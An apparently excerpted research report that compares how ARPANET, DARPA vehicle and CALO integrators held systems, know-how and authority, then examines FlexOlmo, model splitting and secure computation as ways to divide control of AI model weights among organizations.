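In 1967 ARPA was planning the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to link the large computers at the universities and companies it funded. Under the first plan, every computer would dial the others by telephone and run its own program for finding routes and correcting errors. Wesley Clark of Washington University proposed putting a small computer between each large one and the telephone line. According to BBN's history of the ARPANET, the planners knew that the extra computers would be expensive, but the change would let them design the network without worrying much about differences between the sites' machines and improve it later by changing only the small computers.

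Each small computer hid the network's workings from the large one beside it, which is much the same idea that Parnas published five years later. The planners called the large computers hosts and the small ones Interface Message Processors, or IMPs. An earlier experiment had linked two computers directly. Linking 19 kinds of machine pair by pair would have required 171 separate connections (19 × 18 ÷ 2), whereas a standard interface required only 19.

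ARPA asked for bids in July 1968, received 12 and chose Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, just before Christmas. ARPA made separate agreements with the other main performers, so BBN had less power over them than Boeing, as a lead systems integrator, later had over its subcontractors.

| Party | Job | What it worked from |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA | Set policy, chose contractors and decided who could join | Reports and its own technical staff |
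| BBN | Built, programmed and ran the IMPs | The complete design of the switching network |
| Host sites | Connected their own computers | BBN's interface specification |
| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Measured the network's performance | Statistics that the IMPs collected |
| Network Analysis Corporation | Calculated good layouts for the network | Costs, expected traffic and reliability |
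| Telephone companies | Supplied the lines | Locations and dates |

BBN had no factory, so Honeywell made the computers and built special circuits to BBN's design. Each host site had to build its own side of the connection. Frank Heart, who led the BBN team, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Frank Heart* (2009) that every day BBN spent on the specification left the sites one day less to build. BBN issued it a few months after the contract began in January 1969, and the first IMP was due at UCLA in September. The manufacturer of UCLA's computer thought its part would take about a year and a half, so a graduate student, Mike Wingfield, built UCLA's side himself and finished in time.

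The written specification didn't answer every question, and Robert Kahn, who wrote most of it, also became a main contact for the host sites. Still, the division of labour worked well. BBN delivered the first four IMPs on time and within its budget, without having to learn the inner workings of four different host computers.

### How BBN controlled the network

BBN hardly compartmentalized its work internally. The three programmers who wrote the IMP software each concentrated on one part, but all of them knew the whole program "inside out", according to *The Arpanet IMP Program* by Walden, one of the three. Heart remembered that the hardware engineers could program and the programmers understood the hardware. Like Los Alamos, BBN was open internally and dealt with other organizations through agreed boundaries.

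Heart was also determined that nobody at the host sites should touch an IMP. In its request for bids, ARPA had imagined sites adding their own code to the machines, and some sites asked whether they could use an IMP for other jobs when it was idle. Heart wanted the answer to be "a large, capitalized NO", mainly because he thought an unreliable network would fail.

BBN therefore needed to repair the machines from a distance. From Cambridge, its staff could inspect a running IMP's memory, test its telephone lines and load a new program. All the IMPs ran the same program, and one that crashed could reload it from a neighbour. BBN sent out a new version every few months. ARPA decided who could join the network and what it was for, but in practice BBN could change how every part of the switching network behaved.

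UCLA's measurement centre gave ARPA a second view of the network's performance. Its staff could switch on the collection of statistics in any IMP without going through BBN, but BBN had written the code that did the counting. A tester who relies on the builder's code can find that the network is slow, but may not notice that the counts are wrong. Heart didn't think the centre made much difference to the network's success, and suspected that ARPA gave the sites such contracts partly to keep them interested. But UCLA was measuring his work, so his opinion isn't the best evidence of how useful the measurements were.

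### Faults that belonged to nobody

BBN could fix faults inside the switching network on its own. Early on, heavy traffic could stop an IMP because messages arrived faster than it could deliver them to its host. BBN's engineers found the cause and changed the IMP software.

Faults at the edges of the network were much harder to locate. If someone typed at a terminal and got no reply, the cause might be the terminal, a modem, a telephone line, an IMP or the distant host, but users generally blamed the network. At Ames, a site in California, the network's operators had to lead a huge search for a fault that turned out to be in the local telephone system, which they did not control.

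BBN concluded in its history that the network's operator should have adequate control over everything from the terminal to the host, and that some clearly identified group must be responsible for any device outside that control. The Ames case supports this, though a planner might want a second opinion because BBN was an integrator arguing for more control. The operators had no authority over the telephone system there but still had to learn enough about it to find the fault, just as the integrator in the four-performer AI project has to learn about the data and the code.

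The IMPs could carry a message from one host to another, but the hosts needed common software before a person at one site could use a program at another. Heart compared the problem to telephoning France without knowing French. ARPA did not give the job of solving it to a single integrator. Researchers from the sites, including Steve Crocker of UCLA, worked on it in a committee called the Network Working Group, to which BBN sent Alex McKenzie.

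The committee took years to produce software that allowed any sharing of programs, and Heart thought the result never fulfilled the original plan. BBN had delivered its first machine in nine months. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hosts differed from one another far more than the IMPs did, and the committee's members had other work. Still, it suggests that sharing the integrator's role among equals slows the work. On the other hand, no single organization controlled the software that connected the hosts.

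### The dispute over BBN's source code

BBN didn't want to give anyone outside the company the IMP's source code, the version of a program that people can read and change. McKenzie (2020) recalls in *IMP code*, a message to an internet history mailing list, that BBN's first worry was that graduate students with access to an IMP would tinker with it.

The reason soon became commercial. ARPA had no legal authority to run a communications service permanently, and from 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who managed the network at ARPA, was looking for someone to take it over. BBN set up a committee to consider selling such a service itself. Three committee members got tired of waiting, left, and founded Packet Communications in July 1972, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*. They wanted to take the IMP code with them and argued that it was public property because public money had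 paid for it. BBN refused, since it might soon be competing with them.

Packet Communications asked ARPA to declare that the code was in the public domain. In McKenzie's account, BBN gave in after "a short struggle" and agreed to supply the code to the new company and anyone else who wanted it, for a $100 handling fee.

A page from the German university Hochschule Offenburg gives a different version, in which the quarrel took place in 1974 and 1975. J.C.R. Licklider, who had succeeded Roberts at ARPA, demanded the code so that another organization could run the network. BBN objected that the program was always changing and that it didn't want to publish an obsolete copy. BBN gave in when ARPA threatened to move all of BBN's contracts to other companies.

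McKenzie worked at BBN at the time, though he was writing from memory nearly fifty years later. His version also fits better with Packet Communications' 1972 announcement that it had secured rights to the technology. There may have been two quarrels, one about a competitor's access and a later one about handing over the network. In both accounts BBN had the code, but ARPA had the stronger position because it was paying for the work.

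BBN had some warning that the government might share its material. The cover of its bid, *Interface Message Processors for the ARPA Computer Network* (1968), carried a notice that if BBN won, the government could copy, use or disclose the bid's contents as far as the contract allowed. The notice didn't cover the program BBN wrote afterwards, but the principle was similar.

The code turned out to be less valuable than BBN had feared. McKenzie remembers perhaps two dozen takers and doubts that anyone used it, except possibly Packet Communications. BBN's subsidiary Telenet started with the IMP code and converted it to run on a different Honeywell computer, but soon built its own machine and wrote its own software. Another network copied the ARPANET's design, but its programmers implemented the methods from scratch for their own computers.

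In 2013 a group that included some of the original BBN programmers got the IMP program running again from a faded 1973 printout. They had to recreate the tool that turned the code into machine instructions and use software that imitated the old Honeywell computer. The finished program alone was therefore of limited use to someone without the right hardware and considerable expertise. Model weights are much easier to use, because the computers and software that run them are widely available.

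### A new agency in charge, with BBN still running the network

Roberts also moved from the customer's side, ARPA, to the contractor's, BBN. BBN had been trying to recruit him to run Telenet, and in October 1972 he announced that he would leave ARPA to become Telenet's president. He had an obvious conflict of interest, because he had chosen BBN for the original contract and was responsible for deciding the ARPANET's future. He suggested an outside study of the network's future to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Kahn had moved from BBN to ARPA, so each organization had someone who knew the other well.

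Packet Communications never raised enough money and faded away, but a telephone company bought Telenet, BBN's spin-off, in 1979 for about $58 million. BBN, the integrator, received $13.9 million on a total investment of $5.3 million. Before subtracting that investment, BBN received about four times the estimated $3.5 million that ARPA had paid it for IMPs during the network's first four years.

The outside study, *ARPANET Management Study* (Baran, 1974), cost $118,965. Paul Baran had worked out many of the ideas behind such networks in the early 1960s. He and his colleagues feared that a few companies would dominate the new industry, and recommended a consortium that would set common standards, settle payments between members and keep entry open. The Defense Department considered this and other options for another year, then chose a simpler solution.

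On 1 July 1975 ARPA transferred the ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency (DCA), which already ran military communications. ARPA agreed to help for six months while DCA learned the job. DCA hired BBN to keep operating and maintaining the network, although the agreement implied that DCA could choose someone else after the first year. By 1982 the network had grown from about 60 IMPs to about 90, and BBN was still developing their software.

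The transfer moved authority to a new agency in a single day, but most of the know-how stayed where it was. ARPA could probably have replaced BBN too, especially once the code was public, although a new operator would have had to learn to run a continually changing program on dozens of machines that people relied on.

### Many groups, one Autonomous Land Vehicle

In October 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a large programme to turn research on artificial intelligence into working machines. One of its projects was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a truck that would drive itself. The integrator, the aerospace company Martin Marietta, had the vehicle and a test site in Denver, and was supposed to combine vision and planning software from several research groups.

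Martin Marietta's engineers described an early road-following demonstration in *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985). FlightGlobal's report on a 25th-anniversary party for the project describes a slow vehicle that looked like a motorhome and carried electronics packed in dry ice to keep them cool, but it still calls the programme a success. Lockheed Martin, the successor to Martin Marietta, hosted the party, so the guests had little reason to dwell on what went wrong.

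Autonomous driving is hard to divide among teams because each part depends on how quickly and accurately the others work. Suppose the vision program takes two seconds to find the edges of the road, and the planning program takes another two to choose a path. At 10 km/h the vehicle covers 2.8 metres a second, so it is steering by a picture taken 11 metres back. Both teams may have met their targets, but the vehicle will still run off the road at a sharp bend. The integrator therefore has to specify the timing of each part as well as its output, but nobody knows what timing is good enough until the vehicle has driven.

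Distance made this worse. In early 1986 a researcher from the University of Maryland spent several weeks in Denver, partly to help record pictures from the vehicle's sensors along with its position. Groups elsewhere could then test their vision programs on the recordings. But on a moving vehicle, one bad steering decision changes every picture that follows. The recordings couldn't reproduce this effect, so a program could do well on them and still be unable to recover from its own mistakes.

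A single performer could get round the problem by joining several parts before bringing them to Denver. Hughes Research Laboratories did this with its software for crossing open country, which avoided obstacles and used digital maps to plan a route. *Autonomous cross-country navigation* (Olin and Tseng, 1991) describes how Hughes built perception and planning as one system and ran it on Martin Marietta's vehicle. Hughes had therefore done some of the hardest integration itself, and Martin Marietta's role was closer to hosting the tests.

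The Army also had its own integrators. Leighty and Lane describe a partnership in which DARPA developed the main driving technologies and the Army's tank command combined them with others in demonstrations for potential users. This let the Army try out DARPA's results without taking over Martin Marietta's project, but it meant that one more organization had to learn how the parts fitted together.

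### How Carnegie Mellon came to build a whole vehicle

DARPA had hired Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to work on road following, only one part of the problem. But in the year to January 1987, the university's researchers built two complete driving systems, used two robot vehicles of their own and wrote a common software base for combining the parts. They also passed technology to Martin Marietta.

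One of the vehicles was the NavLab, a truck with room for researchers and their computers. A person or a computer could drive it. Dowling (1987) explains that because everything was on the truck, it didn't depend on radio links or on equipment elsewhere, and the team could take it to any site with an interesting problem. Someone who wrote a vision program could sit in the truck, watch the program fail and correct it the same day, which a group that sent its software to Denver couldn't easily do.

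Carnegie Mellon also rewarded integration, which universities often don't. The Good Science Project, a newsletter on research policy, reports that the university hired and promoted engineers for running projects as well as for publishing papers. Chuck Thorpe, who managed the early vehicle projects, remembered his director telling him not to worry about papers or awards because "That vehicle has to move down the road." Each graduate student improved one component as a dissertation project, and the result had to work within the larger system. Managers sometimes gave a risky component to several students at once. If three students each had an independent 30% chance of success, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would succeed.

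In 1988 one of those students, Dean Pomerleau, built a steering system from a neural network, an early relative of the models that AI companies train today. By 1995 the team had a vehicle that drove itself for 98.5% of a trip across the United States.

The Good Science Project wants more organizations to work like Carnegie Mellon's team, so it naturally chooses a successful example. The 1995 trip came ten years after Martin Marietta's early demonstration and used much better computers, so it doesn't prove that Carnegie Mellon was the better integrator in 1985. But the explanation is plausible. The team had the vehicle, the software and the people in one place, and its managers judged everyone by whether the vehicle moved.

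Anyone dividing an AI project should expect something similar, because a performer that can test its part only inside a working whole has a strong reason to build that whole itself. Carnegie Mellon did this openly, and DARPA benefited by gaining a second group that could build a self-driving vehicle. But if DARPA had wanted to limit who had that ability, a contract for road following would not have kept Carnegie Mellon to its own part.

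### CALO, an assistant from 22 institutions

CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) was part of a DARPA programme to build software assistants that improved with use. The assistant was supposed to do office work such as arranging meetings, taking notes and finding information. SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, led the project. According to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, the project involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions over five years, starting in 2003. The institutions included Carnegie Mellon, the University of Massachusetts and the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition.

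Much of the integration happened in a program called IRIS. *An introduction to CALO* (van Bergen, 2017) explains that IRIS collected data from a person's email, calendar, web browser, chat and files, and put it into one store, described in a common vocabulary. A learning program from one of the universities could then look up a meeting regardless of which calendar software had recorded it. IRIS worked like the ARPANET's standard interface, except that it also had to give terms such as "meeting" the same meaning for everyone.

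The researchers used CALO in their own work while they were building it. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* says this kept them focused on real problems. Using it also let performers see how the whole system behaved, so they could notice when a change to one part made the assistant worse, even if they did not understand one another's code.

Adam Cheyer of SRI, the main contributor to IRIS, left CALO in 2007 to help found Siri, a company SRI created to sell a virtual assistant to the public. The project went on without him, and its programmers rewrote IRIS for Windows that same year. SRI therefore kept enough know-how to continue, though Cheyer took much of it to Siri.

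### How much of Siri came from CALO

SRI could start the company because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets non-profits, universities and small firms own what they invent with federal money. More than 80% of SRI's research had federal funding, and the Act allowed it to license the results to companies. Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) describes how SRI combined two projects, CALO and Vanguard, to create what SRI's Bill Mark called "the basic Siri concept". CALO supplied the idea of an office assistant. Vanguard, a separate SRI project with some industry funding, had studied what people needed from their mobile phones.

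Norman Winarsky, also of SRI, said that the technology SRI had licensed to Siri was only a small part of what CALO had produced (Xconomy reports this too). This doesn't show how much of Siri came from CALO, since a small part of a project with 300 researchers could still be most of a new company's first product. According to Xconomy, Cheyer and other CALO engineers then spent years improving the learning technology and adapting it to phones, so the parts that came from CALO had changed a lot by the time people could use them.

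SRI's *Siri* also credits joint work with EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Carnegie Mellon University says that people who use Siri are using technologies that trace back "in part" to its researchers. All these organizations benefit from being linked to a famous product, and none gives a percentage for its contribution. The safest conclusion is that CALO provided the central idea, several of the key people and some of the technology, while Vanguard and the company's own work provided much of the rest.

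Siri raised $24 million from investors in two rounds. Apple bought the company in April 2010 and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Apple did not acquire CALO as a whole, but it then controlled the licensed technology and could decide what the product did and who could use it.

The other performers kept their own expertise. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a university would normally have had the rights to inventions its staff made with CALO's federal money, and could license them to others. Any earnings from Siri would have depended on whether Siri needed those inventions. The Army used results from the wider DARPA programme in its Command Post of the Future, a planning system that officers could talk to. SRI had the best view of how everything fitted together, and used it more than once. Besides Siri, its spin-offs with links to CALO included a travel guide, a news service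 and a smart calendar.

### What each integrator held

ARPA never tried to restrict these systems to a small group. BBN's history attributes part of the ARPANET's success to the work being unclassified and free of complicated access rules. The programmes are therefore more useful for showing where the finished system, the know-how and the authority end up when nobody tries to restrict them.

| Integrator | Finished system | Know-how | Authority |
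|---|---|---|---|
| BBN (ARPANET) | All the IMPs and their program, but not the hosts | Nearly everything about the switching network | Could change the IMPs' program. The government chose members and contractors |
| Martin Marietta (Autonomous Land Vehicle) | The vehicle and whatever software was running on it | The vehicle and the combined system. Hughes and Carnegie Mellon understood their own software better | Ran the test site. DARPA controlled the money |
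| Carnegie Mellon (NavLab) | The truck and its software | Nearly everything | Chose its own design, but needed DARPA's funding |
| SRI (CALO) | The combined assistant | The integration software and its own components | Could license its own inventions to companies |

ARPA's funding gave it strong control over who had authority over the work. It could make BBN release the code and transfer the network to another agency with a memorandum. It had much less influence over know-how, which moved whenever someone changed jobs. Roberts, Kahn, Cheyer and the founders of Packet Communications all took theirs to a new employer without needing a copy of the code.

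BBN did not need to see inside the hosts, and this part of the ARPANET comes closest to what planners of a divided AI project want. Each site kept its own machine, programs and files and could disconnect them, because the IMPs carried messages between the hosts without merging what the hosts held. Ordinary training merges the contributions into one set of weights, so data owners who wanted the same independence would need a model with separable parts.

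## FlexOlmo: joining model parts trained by separate data owners

FlexOlmo is a language model with separable parts. The research institute Ai2 released it in July 2025 with researchers from four universities. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way for hospitals, banks and other organizations to contribute to a model without handing over text that they can't share. The method reduces joining the parts to a published rule, so it gives some idea of how little an integrator needs to know, although it wasn't designed to prevent any one organization from having a capability.

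### How a mixture of experts works

An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step combines the token with information from the tokens before it, and then a large block of weights called a feed-forward network processes the result. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks in each layer, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Developers usually choose this design to save computing power, since most experts are idle for any given token. FlexOlmo uses it so that different organizations can supply different experts.

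Inside FlexOlmo, each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, x. The router has a row of 4,096 numbers for each expert, and these rows form a table, W. To score an expert, the router multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry in that expert's row and adds up the results. The formula for all the experts' scores is r(x) = Wx.

In an invented example with only two entries, x is (3, 1) and there are three experts.

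| Expert | Row | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 24% |
| Mathematics | (1, 0) | 3 | 67% |
| News | (0, 1) | 1 | 9% |

A function called softmax turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the model uses two experts per token, the layer adds 67% of the mathematics expert's output to 24% of the public expert's and doesn't run the news expert. Since each row belongs to one expert, anyone with the model can add or remove an expert by adding or removing its weights and its row.

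### What each data owner does

Ai2 first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. This took 512 GPUs three days, or about $74,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Every data owner starts from a copy of this model.

The owner then builds a mixture with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward networks. It freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains the other expert on 50 billion tokens of its private text. It also trains a row for the new expert. A separate program turns 1,000 of the owner's documents into lists of 4,096 numbers each, and the row starts as the average of those lists.

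Finally, the owner returns the new expert and its row, but none of the text. The integrator puts the experts side by side and stacks the rows to make the full router. The complete model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token. Seven owners' experts account for about 30 billion of these weights, so each owner returns roughly 4.3 billion.

The owners can work at different times and don't need to communicate. In federated learning, by contrast, an older method for training on scattered data, participants repeatedly send updates to a coordinator who combines them.

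### Why the separately trained experts fit together

Suppose that in the mathematics owner's training, the router gives a token a score of 3 for the mathematics expert and 2 for the public expert. In the code owner's training, the same token scores 12 for the code expert and 11 for the public one. Each private expert wins by one point, so the router appears to work for each owner. But after the merger, the code expert would beat the mathematics expert by nine points, even though that gap doesn't reflect which expert suits the token better.

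This could happen if each owner could change the public expert's row, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't affect a choice between two experts. With the public row frozen, all the owners measure their experts against the same public score. Shi and colleagues describe this as a common coordinate system. The frozen attention layers also help, because every expert learns to take its input from the same layers and pass its output to the same layers.

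In a smaller version with four datasets, the public model alone had an average test score of 36.9. The combined model scored 38.8 without this coordinated training and 46.7 with it, so coordination accounted for most of the improvement over the public model.

It doesn't guarantee a good fit, since no owner compares its expert with another owner's, and two experts may compete for the same tokens. Ai2's team made two adjustments to address this. One subtracts a little from each private expert's score, so the expert must outscore the public one by a margin and trains on a narrower selection of text. This raised the average from 45.8 to 46.7.

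The other adjustment is optional. Each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the integrator uses the public ones to tune the combined router. The average rose again, to 47.8. But the chosen documents show the integrator roughly what the private ones are like.

### How well the joined model performs

The main test used seven datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Some were closed to new users, and others stood in for closed data. One team had all seven, so the experiment doesn't test how the method works across seven organizations, each with its own staff, machines and lawyers. The table gives scores from the 31 test tasks.

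| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code | News writing | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 |
| Expert for that subject, alone | 41.8 at best | 53.1 | 21.0 | 77.7 | 67.5 |
| Best earlier merging method | 47.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 | 54.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 |

The best earlier method, Branch-Train-Merge, averages the predictions of whole models that their owners trained separately. Shi and colleagues report that FlexOlmo beats it by 10.1%. They also report an average gain of 41% over the public model, which is hard to reconcile with their own averages. Those give a smaller but still large gain of about 24% (from 42.4 to 52.4), or about 30% in the four-dataset version.

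To select useful Reddit forums for the training data, the team searched for posts related to questions from MMLU, an exam it also used in testing. This probably made little difference to the results, since the Reddit expert scored 56.1 on MMLU and the public model 55.9. But in a divided project, a data owner could select data this way only if the evaluator shared its questions.

Dividing the work reduced performance somewhat. The team compared the four-dataset version with a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data. Joint training takes about twice as much computing for the same amount of text, so the team ran it once with equal computing and once with equal data.

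| Training | Share of the data | Computing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners (FlexOlmo) | All | 1× | 47.8 |
| Joint | Half | 1× | 46.3 |
| Joint | All | 2× | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo's 1.5-point lead over joint training with equal computing may be noise. These tests used only 100 questions per subtask, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that repeating the training runs to measure the uncertainty would have cost too much. FlexOlmo improved on the public model by 10.9 points, about three-quarters of the 14.6 points gained by joint training on all the data. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* calls its performance very close to that of a model trained on all the data. That is generous, particularly for code, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the jointly trained model scored 27.0. The gap gives a developer that could lawfully pool the data a reason to do so.

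### Can the integrator recover private text?

An expert's weights depend on its owner's text, so whoever receives the expert may be able to recover some of that text. Shi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it generate the next 256 ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original.

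| Model under attack | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not trained on this data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| Model trained 100 times over on a small dataset, to check the attack | 60% |

The public model's score is above zero because some openings have only one likely continuation. The extra 0.6 percentage points for FlexOlmo amount to 60 documents in 10,000, which would matter much more for patient records than for mathematics web pages. The integrator can also run a single expert without the others, not just the merged model. The test counted only near-copies, so it would have missed someone's diagnosis if the model's output gave it in different words.

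The router row may also reveal information about the owner's private documents. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, points out that FlexOlmo's row starts as the average of those documents. It overstates the exposure a little by treating this average as what the owner shares, because training changes the row before the owner returns it. *MetaMoE* blends the private average with an average of public documents, but an integrator who knew how many of each were used could subtract the public part.

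For sensitive data, Ai2's team recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number, ε. Apart from a small allowance, including or leaving out one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

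The FlexOlmo team didn't train any experts with differential privacy. *RAPTOR* (2026) applied it to other mixture-of-experts models, on short tasks such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. On one of these models, its method scored 0.7 to 4.5 points higher than a standard private method at ε = 1, and 0.3 to 2.2 points higher at ε = 8. But in a separate audit, attackers trying to work out which records a model had trained on generally did better against this method than against other private ones. The results suggest that private training can suit models with experts, but they don't show that it would work as well for an owner training on 50 billion tokens.

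### What changed in 2026

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting text, as in pretraining. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended FlexOlmo's approach to post-training, with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Several of the researchers had also worked on FlexOlmo, so this isn't an independent test, but it did expose a weakness in the original method.

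With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool-use training. Calling a tool requires new tokens, which the frozen layers couldn't learn. When the team unfroze the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back, the score rose to 46.4. For experts trained by trial and error, the team also had to unfreeze the attention layers.

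The experts therefore no longer shared identical layers, so the integrator also had to average the layers that had changed and then train the router on 5% of the post-training examples, drawn from every domain. Each owner would have to share some of its data or supply a substitute. The owners also needed general examples from the centre. A mathematics expert trained only on mathematics examples scored 25.8 overall, compared with 36.8 when the team mixed in general examples.

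The joined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 47.8 when the post-training was repeated on all the domains together and 50.5 when an earlier stage of training was repeated as well. When the team replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9 and scores in the other subjects changed by less than two points. But changing the common model meant retraining every expert, so in a project with separate owners, whoever controls the common model could create work for all of them.

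*FlexMoRE* (2026) makes the experts smaller by storing some of them as low-rank changes, which replace a large table of numbers with the product of two thin ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, but two thin tables of rank 64 have about 524,000 in total. The method cut the number of weights by 67% and could also improve performance. Reasoning tasks needed higher ranks than knowledge tasks, so the common recipe can't simply set one rank for every owner.

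Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that Danish Foundation Models, a project to build open models for Danish, based its architecture on FlexOlmo. Ai2 wants to publicize such uses, but this one suggests that the integrator's job can move to an organization that didn't invent the method.

### What the integrator still holds

FlexOlmo divides know-how among organizations better than an ordinary training project does. The integrator doesn't need to know how an owner collected or cleaned its text, and couldn't retrain that owner's expert without that text. If the joined model is bad at arithmetic, the integrator can remove one expert at a time, see which removal changes the score, and ask that expert's owner to investigate. But the integrator may still have to learn a lot about how the experts interact, especially after post-training.

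Whoever assembles the model receives every expert, and so holds the complete system and can copy or run it. Ai2 meant to share its model. According to Ai2's *Flex public 7B 1T*, the merged version it published has 33 billion weights, about one expert fewer than the largest version in the experiments.

Owners also have less authority than Ai2's announcement implies by promising that they can deactivate their data "at any time". Removing an expert works technically. Without the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. But whoever runs the model has to remove the expert, and an owner can't delete it from copies that others have downloaded. If the integrator tuned the router on public documents chosen to resemble the owner's, the router's remaining rows may also keep a slight trace of that choice.

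Ai2, which designed the common model, has a different kind of authority. It chose the architecture, the public training text and the rules for joining, and an owner who changed the frozen layers would risk producing an expert that didn't fit the common model. Each owner's 50 billion tokens were also only a twentieth of the number used to train the public model.

Since the joining rule is public, the owners could assemble the model themselves without a central integrator. But each owner that did so would need everyone else's experts. If all seven owners assembled the model, and each had the 5% chance of a breach used in the earlier calculation, a thief would have about a 30% chance of being able to steal the complete model from at least one of them. To avoid this, the owners would need a method that keeps the weights divided even while the model is running.

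## Model splitting and Agora: training weights that no participant holds in full

One way to stop any organization from running a model alone is to give each a different part and let only the results of calculations pass between them. Nobody has to assemble the full model, whereas FlexOlmo's data owners hand over their finished experts for assembly. Researchers at DeepMind proposed this approach in 2018 as a way to share control of a neural network. In 2026 Pluralis Research used a version of it to train a language model over the internet, although Pluralis could have put the pieces together.

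### Alice, Bob and the missing layer

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes two parties who share a network. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. In each training step, Alice runs an example through her layer and sends Bob the layer's outputs, called activations. Bob runs these through the remaining layers, measures the error and works out how to change his weights. He then sends back the gradients, which Alice uses to change hers. Running the finished model also requires both of them, so either can block its use.

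But Bob has nearly the whole network and might train a replacement for Alice's layer. Martic and colleagues call this task model completion. They assume an attacker who has all the training data and every weight except the missing ones, and define the hardness of the task as a ratio:

hardness = cost of the fastest retraining ÷ original cost of reaching the same performance

If the original training took 100 days and Bob can recover the network's performance in 40, the hardness is 0.4. It can't exceed 1, because Bob could always train the whole network from scratch.

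The team trained several networks, reset one layer at a time to random values and measured how long recovery took. Some networks learned to label photographs from the ImageNet collection. The others learned by trial and error to play Atari games or to act in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds. The table gives the median hardness of recovering full performance by retraining either the whole network or only the reset layer, whichever was faster.

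| Network | Task | First layer missing | A later layer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.34 to 0.36 |
| A3C | Atari | 0.66 | 0.47, falling to 0.11 for one output layer |
| Rainbow, without its record of past play | Atari | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Rainbow, with that record | Atari | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| IMPALA | DeepMind Lab | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

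The game-playing networks were generally harder to complete. A damaged network can't produce good examples of play to learn from, so it has to explore the game again. Rainbow needed much less training to recover when it was given its old record of play. To protect such a network, Alice and Bob therefore have to protect its training records as well as its weights.

The number of weights a party holds is a poor guide to its power over the other parties. A3C's first layer has 8,192 weights, less than 1% of the total, but replacing it took 66% of the original training. A later layer with 93% of the weights took only 33%. Giving four organizations a quarter of the weights each might therefore not give them equal control.

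All these figures are upper bounds on hardness, because Martic and colleagues tried only a handful of retraining methods and an attacker might find a faster one. Their AlexNet results suggest how much the method matters. Recovering 90% of the network's improvement took half the original time, whichever layer was missing. But the team had halved the time before the first cut in the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, from 60,000 batches to 30,000. The ratio of one half therefore probably reflects the schedule rather than the value of the missing layer.

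An attacker may also be satisfied with a slightly worse model. For ResNet50, recovering 90% of the improvement took only 2% to 15% as much training as it originally took to reach that level. But the experiments removed only one layer at a time, and an attacker with only half a network would presumably have more to recover. The networks were also small and did not include a language model, so the results aren't a reliable guide to how hard it would be to steal a modern one.

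### Hiding weights during a calculation

Model splitting leaves each party with readable weights. Three other methods hide the weights even from the machines that use them.

Secure multiparty computation divides each number into shares that look random. For example, three parties could split a weight of 7 into 12, −9 and 4. To double it, each party doubles its own share, and the results (24, −18 and 8) add up to 14. The parties must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, so a neural network, which performs billions of multiplications, runs slowly. The parties can't learn the weights unless enough of them collude.

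Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. One organization could then run the whole model while several others each hold part of the key needed to read the results.

In 2018 Martic and colleagues cited overheads of more than 24 times for multiparty computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. Both methods have improved since but were still slow in later tests. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong and colleagues had three parties run a Llama model with 7 billion weights, which took about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take over eight hours. In *THOR* (2024), Moon and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 encrypted tokens with BERT, a far smaller model. Their system encrypted only the user's text, and encrypting the weights as well would have taken longer. These figures are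 for running a finished model, and training one requires vastly more calculation.

A secure enclave is much faster. It is a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Several organizations could each send an encrypted part of the model to the enclave, which would join the parts and run them. They would first check a signed statement from the chip identifying the program it is running. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of protection on Nvidia's H100 chips and found that it slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%, and larger models hardly at all.

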